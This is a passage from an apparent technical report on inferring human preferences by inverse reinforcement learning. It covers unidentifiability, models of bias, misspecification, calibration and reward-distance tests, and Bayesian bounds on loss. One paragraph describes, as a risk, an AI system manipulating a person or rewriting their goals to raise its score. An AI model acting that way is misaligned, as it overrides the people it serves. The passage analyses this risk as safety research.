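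Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. If the measure counts a program's running time, the indifferent explanation still looks as simple as before, because its program only has to run the policy. If the planner and the utility function must instead be about equally complex, a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in others would meet that requirement.

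A more promising reply is to assume a little about rationality, namely that Bob does better than chance by his own utility function. This excludes the anti-rational and anti-greedy explanations. It also excludes the indifferent one, since Bob can't do better than chance when everything is worth zero. The greedy explanation remains, because under it Bob is rewarded for whatever he does and so never makes a mistake. If utility may depend only on the kind of place Bob is in, the greedy explanation is excluded too, and only the rational explanation is left in the table.

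Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and accept that they are needed. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some normative assumptions. But we can't confirm these assumptions by watching Bob, and the two used here are too weak to determine whether staying home on Mondays is a mistake.

An observer can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls, or matches, the bet of an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want his money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. An observer could tell which by reading her program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below half. This could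 work for software whose variables have a known meaning. For a person, someone would first have to find out what the corresponding parts of the brain represent.

The theorem's setting is also fairly narrow. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the theorem concerns learning the reward function and the behavioural model at the same time from a single stream of data. An observer with another source of information, such as tasks with known rewards, is in a better position.

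### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a planner if it had some of this help. They simulated agents on random 14 × 14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or penalising cells. There were six kinds of agent:

- an optimal one;
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter;
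- a myopic one, which looked only a few steps ahead;
- an overconfident one, which expected the most likely outcome of a move more strongly than it should;
- an underconfident one, with the opposite error.

Each kind came in two versions, with and without softmax noise, which makes 12 agents.

Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps, and added one of two further assumptions. The first was that some of the rewards are known. A network learned the planner from 7,000 policies whose rewards it was given, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The second was that the agent is close to optimal. In this case the network was given 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased agents' policies.

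They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results over the noiseless and noisy agents gives:

| Method | Noiseless agents | Noisy agents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network assumes softmax choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
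| Network learns the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learns both, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network learns both, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning, assumes near-optimal choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Methods that learn the planner have the best overall averages, but much of their advantage comes from not having to know whether the agent is noisy. An observer who knew this, and assumed softmax choice for noisy agents and optimal choice for noiseless ones, would do about as well as the method that starts near optimal. Knowing some of the rewards adds eight points for noisy agents and nothing for noiseless ones. The clearest benefit is for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the score rises from about 76 to nearly 99.

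The network was also a poor substitute for exact planning. For an optimal agent, exact planning earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods. Exact planning also beat both methods for every noiseless biased agent, although it assumed the wrong planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for noiseless agents, but exact planning did very badly with several noisy agents.

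The method with no starting assumption learned from 8,000 policies, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

### When mistakes are informative

If the observer knows how a person errs, the errors can reveal more than perfect choices would. If we ignore the time cost, a Bob who chooses perfectly and doesn't discount goes to Veg whenever the later benefit of his salad is above 10, so an observer who sees him go there learns only that the benefit is above 10. A Bob who is a naive hyperbolic discounter ends up at Donut South, Donut North or Veg depending on how large that benefit is, so an observer who knows his discount rate can tell which of three ranges it falls in.

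In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found the same effect in simulations. On a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two rewards, a rational agent takes a detour to the larger reward whether the nearer one is worth 1 or 0. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so its path distinguishes the two cases. In small random MDPs, all but one of the kinds of irrationality they tried had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was based on how people perceive gains and losses.

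They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate reward functions. The observer's uncertainty, measured by entropy, fell by half after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead. It barely fell after watching one who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four reward functions.

These benefits disappear if the observer uses the wrong model. Someone who takes the short-sighted agent for a softmax chooser will conclude that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the one it passed up, even though the agent never considered the farther one. In some of the simulations, the posterior was worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. The model didn't have to be exact, though. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength worked much better than assuming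 softmax. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than assuming softmax.

An agent's choices can also be informative because it is still learning. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) describe a choice between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If each action gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. But a beginner who gets an apple probably prefers apples if they then repeat the action, and bananas if they switch.

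Giles and Chan then simulated learners on a 5 × 5 gridworld with 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly assumed a fixed policy, the true candidate's probability was barely above 4% after 181 paths. The early paths misled the observer most, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them. Treating an experienced agent as a learner had a similarly bad effect on the inference. As in the other study, allowing for learning usually worked even when some details of the learning model were wrong.

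Much of the later work therefore models one particular kind of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes odd choices to imperfect memory and infers how the memory works, although it assumes both the person and the observer know the rules of the environment. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) starts from a known reward function and infers which obstacles a driver fails to notice. For comparison, it fits a standard IRL model with unlimited attention, which can explain driving over ice only by adding a bonus for ice.

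An agent's choices may also look like errors because the observer's records are incomplete. Doctors, for example, often know things about a patient that are not recorded, so a sensible treatment can look like a mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a reasonable alternative explanation to a strange preference.

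### How much error the softmax model tolerates

An observer who can't identify the error may still get a useful answer from a softmax model. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred rewards have the same best policies as the true ones if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The proof assumes unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function.

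Suppose a donut lover chooses the better direction nine times out of ten at every fork, however little is at stake. An observer who assumes softmax with α = 1 will infer a difference of 2.2 in value at each fork, although the real difference at the start is 0.1. The observer will still correctly conclude that Donut South is best, but will greatly overestimate how much worse Donut North would be. For the observer to rank every policy correctly, and not just find the best one, the agent has to be a softmax chooser and the observer can be wrong only about α.

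The tempted Bob fails even the weaker condition. He usually turns left beside Donut North, which is the worse choice by his undiscounted utilities. The softmax model can handle errors if the best action is still the most common one, but many systematic biases make a worse action more common.

A wrong discount factor can do more damage, as the two-cell street shows. Suppose Bob gets 1 for each step that ends in B, and his discount factor is 0.90. In either cell, the better action is worth 1 more than the other. The difference would also be 1 with a discount factor of 0.91, so an observer who assumes 0.91 can fit his softmax choices perfectly with the correct utilities.

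But potential shaping gives other utility functions that fit equally well. One of them uses a potential of 1,000 in A and 0 in B. Staying in A then has a utility of 0.91 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −90 per step, and moving from A to B has a utility of −1,000 + 1 = −999. Now suppose an assistant takes this function and plans for Bob with the correct discount factor:

| Plan, starting in A | Total with 0.91 | Total with 0.90 |
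|---|---|---|
| Stay in A forever | −1,000 | −900 |
| Move to B and stay there | −989 | −990 |

The assistant would take Bob to the noodle shop with 0.91, but with 0.90 it keeps him away. The shaping no longer cancels, so an error of 0.01, multiplied by a potential of 1,000, acts like a bonus of 10 for each step in A, which outweighs the 1 he gets in B. A smaller error could have the same effect with a larger potential.

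*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred function at least 0.5 from the true one, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

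These are worst cases, which a single bad pair of reward functions can produce. The observer can avoid the example above by assigning utility only to kinds of place, which rules out the large potential. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions can help if the true one is still included.

They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the rewards. If Tom values the Italian restaurant 0.01 more than the French one, he chooses it 50.25% of the time at α = 1, and if he values it 0.01 less, 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed frequency reverses his inferred preference. This case seems less worrying than the theorem suggests, because the distance measure doesn't reflect how strongly Tom cares, and a wrong recommendation would lower his utility by only 0.01.

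*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) gives a more favourable result. Its demonstrator behaves exactly as the softmax model predicts for a reward function slightly different from the true one, and this function is the same in every environment. The learned rewards then work about as well in new environments as the demonstrator does, apart from error due to limited data. Such a demonstrator could be someone who slightly misunderstands a task, but not the tempted Bob, because the reward function that best fits his walk is that of a donut lover.

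### Better predictions and worse preferences

In a 2017 post on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans argue that predictive accuracy isn't a reliable way to detect a wrong model. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could get all 100 right, but may do worse overall than the first observer after a small mistake about how the person pursues it.

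Applying Bayes' rule can lead to the same error. Suppose that each day the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives the task a probability of 0.99, while the model that includes the goal gives the correct action a probability of 0.94. The evidence favours the false model by 1.8 to 1 after 100 days, and by 3.2 to 1 after a second such project. Yet if a short cut to the goal appears, the false model will predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

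In Shah and colleagues' experiments, choosing the method that best predicted the optimal agent's actions would have meant choosing one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless. They tested the predictions after the walls had moved. The method with no starting assumption was right 72.4% of the time, the best of all, but its rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Exact planning was right 25.7% of the time, the worst of all, but its rewards earned 98.1%. Several actions are often equally good, which partly explains the low accuracy.

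Steinhardt and Evans expect the problem to be worse for long-term plans, because the records are often short or incomplete. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. An observer with only those records could easily conclude that the student reads the notes for pleasure.

Testing predictions in many new situations would expose some of these errors, but not all. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The hypothesis that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Most people would still not want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes. They base that judgement on their experience of addiction, which nobody knows how to state as a formal assumption.

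For AI alignment, this means that a system can predict people extremely well and still be wrong about what they want. If it adopts the greedy explanation, it will treat everything people do as exactly what they want, including what they regret. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that if a person doesn't pursue their own goals perfectly, a system that can influence them can score higher by taking control of their behaviour. It may even gain by giving them new goals that are easier to satisfy. Suppose leaving a person alone scores 50, while changing their goals scores 48 if measured by the old goals and 100 if measured by the new ones. If the system assigns just a 10% chance to the new goals being the right measure, the expected score from changing them is 53.2, so it changes them.

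One response is to allow for every explanation that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for AI systems, examining which actions a system might take in a new situation under any model of the world consistent with its behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, who still consider IRL promising, mention a different idea, which is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. If such choices reflect people's values more closely, predicting them would be enough. How to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm was unsolved when they wrote, and the idea relies on its own normative assumption that people choose better when they reflect.

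## Testing whether the inferred utility is right

The observer can't compare the inferred utility function with Bob's true one, but can test the method on simulated agents, check whether the inferred function fits Bob's behaviour, and see how well it predicts choices not used to infer it. Starting with the simulations makes sense because they are easy to run, and a program that fails on them can't be trusted on Bob.

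### Recovering known utilities

The observer draws a candidate utility function from the prior, simulates a walk by an agent with that function, and computes the posterior as if the function were unknown. Over many repetitions the posterior should be calibrated, so that answers held with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

On Bob's map at $\alpha = 1$, if Bob walks to Noodle, the posterior probability that he is a noodle lover is 0.81. Out of 1,000 simulated Bobs, about 314 go to Noodle, and about 255 of those (81%) should be noodle lovers. Chance typically moves that percentage by only two points, so a result of 70% would point to a mistake in the program. With 50 simulated Bobs, only about 16 would go to Noodle, and a result of 70% could easily happen by chance.

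Passing this test shows that the program inverts its own model correctly. To learn what happens when the model is wrong, the observer has to simulate agents who choose in some other way. Suppose the simulated Bobs foresee their own noise, while the observer assumes that they expect to play perfectly later:

| Walk | Observer's confidence in the leading candidate | How often that candidate is right |
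|---|---|---|
| Donut South | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Donut North | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Noodle | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Veg | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The observer is slightly overconfident about the doughnut walks, but this does little harm. Leaving temptation out of the observer's model is much worse. At $\alpha = 5$, if half of the simulated Veg lovers are naive discounters, the observer assigns a probability of 99.96% to Bob liking doughnuts best after a walk to Donut North, but this conclusion is right 51% of the time.

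A method can also be better calibrated about actions than about rewards. In gridworld tests by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL's 90% intervals contained only about half of the true rewards but 73% of the expert's true action probabilities. Someone who checked only the action probabilities would have underestimated how poorly calibrated the reward intervals were, so the test should check the quantity the observer plans to use.

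### Does any candidate fit the walk?

A posterior can be close to 1 for a candidate that fits terribly. Suppose the observer sets $\alpha$ to 1,000 and Bob walks to Donut North. A donut lover would pass the nearer branch with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1000\times 0.1}} \approx 4\times 10^{-44}.$$

The walk has a probability below $10^{-700}$ under each of the other two candidates, so the donut lover's posterior is 1 to hundreds of decimal places. But if Bob had no preferences and tossed a coin at every corner, he would take the same walk with probability 1/8, which is about $10^{42}$ times its probability if he is a donut lover.

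Even a correct model can give the observed path a tiny probability. If an agent makes 100 moves on an open grid and has four equally good options each time, any particular path has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. The test should therefore compare the observed path's probability with those of paths the fitted model usually produces. At $\alpha = 1000$, the donut lover goes to Donut South with a probability close to 1, so a walk with probability $10^{-44}$ is far less likely than the model's usual walks.

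With more evenings, the observer can make the comparison using counts. Suppose Bob goes to Donut North on 15 evenings out of 20 and to Donut South on the other five. The donut-lover hypothesis gets nearly all of the posterior probability, yet at $\alpha = 1$ a donut lover would visit Donut North 15 or more times in only about one in 1,300 sets of 20 evenings. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem, because even at the most favourable value, about 2, the figure is one in 220. As before, the solution is to give each branch its own utility.

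### New evenings and new maps

An observer who keeps adding candidate utility functions can eventually fit any record of past walks. The observer should therefore set aside the walks from some evenings, infer the utility function from the rest, and test whether it predicts the walks set aside.

The observer should score whole walks or free choices, because every candidate utility function predicts forced moves correctly. Three of the four moves to Donut South are forced, so tossing a coin for the other one would predict 87.5% of the moves correctly on average. A better score is the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to each held-out walk, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

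Held-out evenings on the old map may still not separate explanations that agree there. From the office, both the donut lover and the walk-averse Bob go to Donut South more often than anywhere else. Now suppose that Donut South closes and Bob knows it. At $\alpha = 1$, the predictions are:

| Candidate | Donut North | Noodle | Veg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Walk-averse | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

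If Bob starts eating noodles about half the time, the observer mistook a dislike of walking for a taste for doughnuts. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inferred goals in this way, to predict what an agent would do in a new situation or after its surroundings changed.

If the observer predicts Bob's choices well on held-out evenings but badly on a changed map, that suggests the observer attached utility to the wrong thing, such as a corner instead of a kind of food. Bob might also not know that the map has changed, so it is safer to run the test after he has seen the closed shop. Even success on a changed map isn't conclusive. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the method that predicted best after the walls moved had inferred rewards that were nearly useless for planning.

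### The loss from acting on the answer

If someone will use the inferred utility function to make decisions, the most direct test is to measure how much value those decisions lose. The policy loss, $V^*_R - V^\pi_R$, is the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen policy $\pi$ under the true utility function $R$. Brown and Niekum call it the expected value difference.

Suppose a friend assumes Bob is a donut lover and sends him to Donut South. The loss is 0 if Bob is a donut lover, 1.7 if he is a Veg lover and 1.9 if he is a noodle lover. After one observed walk to Donut South, the average loss over the posterior is 0.63.

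Policy loss depends on where the agent starts, so a wrong utility function can have zero loss from some starting positions. If the walk-averse Bob is treated as a donut lover, the loss is 0 when he starts at the office but 4 when he starts in the cell above Noodle. Policy loss is also hard to interpret without a scale, so researchers often report it as a share of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

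### Distances between utility functions

A reward distance compares two utility functions directly, without choosing a policy first. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other won't do, because potential shaping and a change of scale can alter every number without affecting behaviour. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) deals with shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

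where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. If someone has added a potential, its terms cancel in this expression. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of adjusted rewards over some chosen mix of moves. It runs from 0 to 1.

EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, which is convenient when the map is unknown or likely to change. But the moves it uses to compare functions can include impossible ones. Two functions could seem far apart because they assign different values to stepping straight from the office into the noodle shop, even though the agent can't make that move.

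STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions that can take the map into account. Each distance removes from both functions whatever has no effect on how policies rank in that environment, scales the functions to the same size, and measures the remaining difference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a distance of this kind, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies the same way.

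On Bob's map, we can get one by listing the total utilities of the four walks, subtracting their average, scaling the list to length 1, and halving the distance between two such lists. These are the results when the observer has inferred the donut lover's utilities and somebody else's are true:

| True utility function | Distance | Policy loss at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Veg lover | 0.90 | 1.7 |
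| Walk-averse | 0.36 | 0 |
| Donut lover who values Donut North at 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

In the walk-averse row, the distance reveals a disagreement that doesn't affect the best choice at the office. Someone who only wants to recommend a restaurant there might reasonably ignore the disagreement.

The distance can also be small when the disagreement matters. Suppose a fifth walk ends in a river, which is worth −100 to everybody. Sending the Veg lover to Donut South still loses 1.7, but the distance between the donut lover and the Veg lover falls from 0.90 to 0.02, because they agree about the river and its value is much larger than their difference over food.

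If the distance between two utility functions depends on the map, it may change on a different map. Earlier, we used potential shaping to construct a Bob who cares only about particular moves. On the original map, he ranks every policy exactly as the donut lover does, so the distance between their utility functions is 0. After Noodle and Donut North swap buildings, the distance is 0.66.

### Limiting the loss when the truth is unknown

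Outside a simulation, nobody can compute the true policy loss or the distance to the true utility function. But the posterior gives a probability to each candidate utility function, and so to each possible loss. If a friend sends Bob to Veg again after one walk there, the loss is 0 with probability 0.88, 2.2 if Bob is a noodle lover and 2.3 if he is a donut lover. The smallest limit on the loss that holds with at least 95% probability is therefore 2.3. After a second walk to Veg, the probability that Bob is a Veg lover is 0.99, so this limit drops to 0.

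Brown and Niekum extended this idea to posteriors that have to be sampled. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute values of the feature weights add up to 1.
2. For each one, compute how much the policy under test would lose compared with the best policy for that reward function.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position $k = \big\lceil Nq + z\sqrt{Nq(1-q)} - \tfrac12 \big\rceil$.

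Here $q$ is the share of the posterior that the limit should cover, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence in the limit itself. The term with $z$ raises the rank of the reported loss to allow for the finite sample. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 sampling steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 reward functions. For $q = 0.95$ they would report the 478th smallest loss, and for $q = 0.99$ the 494th.

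They tested the limits on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards, and moves went sideways 30% of the time. The demonstrator was perfect, and an earlier IRL method supplied the policies to be tested. The table gives the average amount by which each limit exceeded the true loss, alongside a guarantee derived by Syed and Schapire (2008):

| Demonstrations | Limit for $q = 0.95$ | Limit for $q = 0.99$ | Earlier guarantee |
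|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

The 0.95 limit was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of the tests, and the 0.99 limit in all of them. The earlier guarantee also held in every test, but with so few demonstrations its limit is no lower than the largest possible loss. That loss is 10, because the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Brown and Niekum calculate that the guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as their 0.95 limit is after one.

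With nine demonstrations, the limits were also high enough for bad policies in more than 95% of tests, even when the policy chose a wrong action in 64 of the 81 cells.

Another simple way to limit the loss is to assume the worst reward function possible, without asking whether the demonstrations make it plausible. In a simulated driving task, Brown and Niekum used both approaches to rank three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving:

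| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case limit | Posterior limit, $q = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case method ranked the safe driver last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the safe driver's preference for one lane was the largest visible difference between the two, and the worst reward function puts all its weight on lanes. The posterior limit ranked the policies correctly, because the demonstrator's swerves around other cars make it improbable that only lanes matter.

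Such a limit depends on the posterior being accurate. Brown and Niekum's limits were often too low when they set $\alpha$ too high for a noisy demonstrator. Leaving out the right explanation can be worse. After five evenings at Donut North, an observer with the three original candidates is more than 99% sure that Bob is a donut lover, so the 0.99 limit on the loss from sending him to Donut South is 0. If Bob actually wants salad and gives in to temptation, each evening he is sent there loses 9.7 by his undiscounted utilities.

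The posterior can also underestimate a good policy. In Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. The optimal policy, which scores 100 under the true rewards, averaged only 64 under ValueWalk's posterior because it crosses cells that the expert never visited and that, as far as the observer knows, might be bad. The policy planned for the posterior mean averaged 112 under the posterior, although its true score was 75. A high estimated loss may therefore reflect too little data rather than a poor policy.

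### Comparing the answers with people's

People infer each other's goals all the time, so another test is whether they draw the same conclusion as the program. The group that developed the 2005 model of action understanding ran three such experiments with mazes and published them in 2009. Participants from a pool at MIT watched a dot move through a grid 17 cells wide and were told the dot was an intelligent alien.

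In the first experiment, the animation paused partway and people rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared these judgments with four models. Three use Bayes' rule and softmax planning, but differ in whether the alien has one fixed goal, can change its goal, or can visit a subgoal on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that considers only the latest move. The table gives the correlations with people's average judgments, from a procedure that guards against overfitting:

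| Experiment | People | Animations or trials | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal so far | 16 | 99 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 16 | 95 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future route | 23 | 32 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb's correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings in the first experiment is weak evidence for it, because the alien's latest move points towards its goal on most paths, so even a crude model agrees with people. The informative trials were those where the alien had walked around a wall with a gap in it and its latest moves suited goals A and B equally well. People rated A almost twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The planning models produced the same result, while the rule of thumb rated the two goals about equally likely.

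The best assumption about goals also depended on the task, and a fixed goal, which this report's three candidates have, did worst or nearly worst in all three experiments. But the alien's paths included deliberate changes of direction, so this doesn't show that fixed tastes are a poor model of someone walking to dinner.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied how people infer preferences from choices that involved no movement. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices between bags of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked, or could tolerate, a particular item X. Choosing X alone over four other single sweets ranked highest. Choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a single sweet ranked much lower, since almost anyone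 would take the bigger bag.

Their model is the softmax rule with $\alpha = 1$, inverted by Bayes' rule. For sweets, its ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model ranked choices by the expected utility of X or by the probability that X was the best item. The students also agreed less with each other about shocks, which limits how well any single model can fit them.

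Jern and colleagues then removed parts of Bayes' rule to see whether people needed them. Ranking the choices only by how probable they would be if X were the favourite gave correlations of −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks. Someone who likes X best is more likely to choose it over one alternative than over two, but choosing it over two is better evidence of that preference, because someone with other tastes would be even less likely to do it. In an illustration with two possible utilities per item, the probability of choosing X falls from 0.59 with one alternative to 0.42 with two, while the posterior rises from 0.73 to 0.77. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly, which supports including noise in the choice model.

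*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) adds speech to the evidence about an agent's goal. A human and a robot work together to get the human to one of four gems in a gridworld with locked doors and coloured keys. At the start, the human may say something like "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The observer's model combines softmax planning with the language model GPT-3, which estimates how likely that sentence is under each plan.

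Ying and colleagues recruited 120 people and made 20 animations from six maps. Half of the participants saw the instructions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the model ignored the instructions that people had seen, the correlation fell to 0.87.

Because the experimenters had chosen the gem in each animation, they could also check who was right. The table gives the average probability assigned to the correct gem:

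| | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

One sentence at the start was about as informative as watching half of the actions. The model did somewhat better than people throughout, but it had an advantage because automated planning had produced many of the paths. Ying and colleagues had also chosen the model's noise level to match people's answers.

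A model's predictions can correlate closely with people's judgments without being accurate. Halfway through, without instructions, people gave the correct gem a probability of only 0.44, so a model that matched them closely could still be wrong much of the time. Agreement with people is evidence that they reason similarly to the model, but not that the inferred utility is true. In Jern and colleagues' study and the restaurant stories of Evans and colleagues, there was no real chooser whose tastes could be used to check it.

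### Agents trained on a known goal

AI agents trained by reinforcement learning offer another check, because their trainers know which reward they used. Bajgar and colleagues' Atari experts were of this kind. The observer saw 20 recorded games, and the researchers then compared both the game scores of the learned policies and the log-likelihood of expert actions in games held back for testing (closer to zero is better):

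| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| Q-based Variational IRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

In Pong, AVRIL predicted the expert's actions better than IQ-Learn did but played far worse. The two methods compute action probabilities differently, so their log-likelihoods aren't strictly comparable, but this result is another reason to measure prediction and policy loss separately.

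An agent's learned goal can also differ from the reward used to train it. Suppose someone trains a program to find doughnuts on maps where the doughnut shop is always the nearest restaurant. The program can earn full reward by learning to enter whichever restaurant is closest. An observer who infers that the program avoids walking would fail a test against the training reward, but would correctly predict that it enters the noodle shop on a map where that shop is closer.
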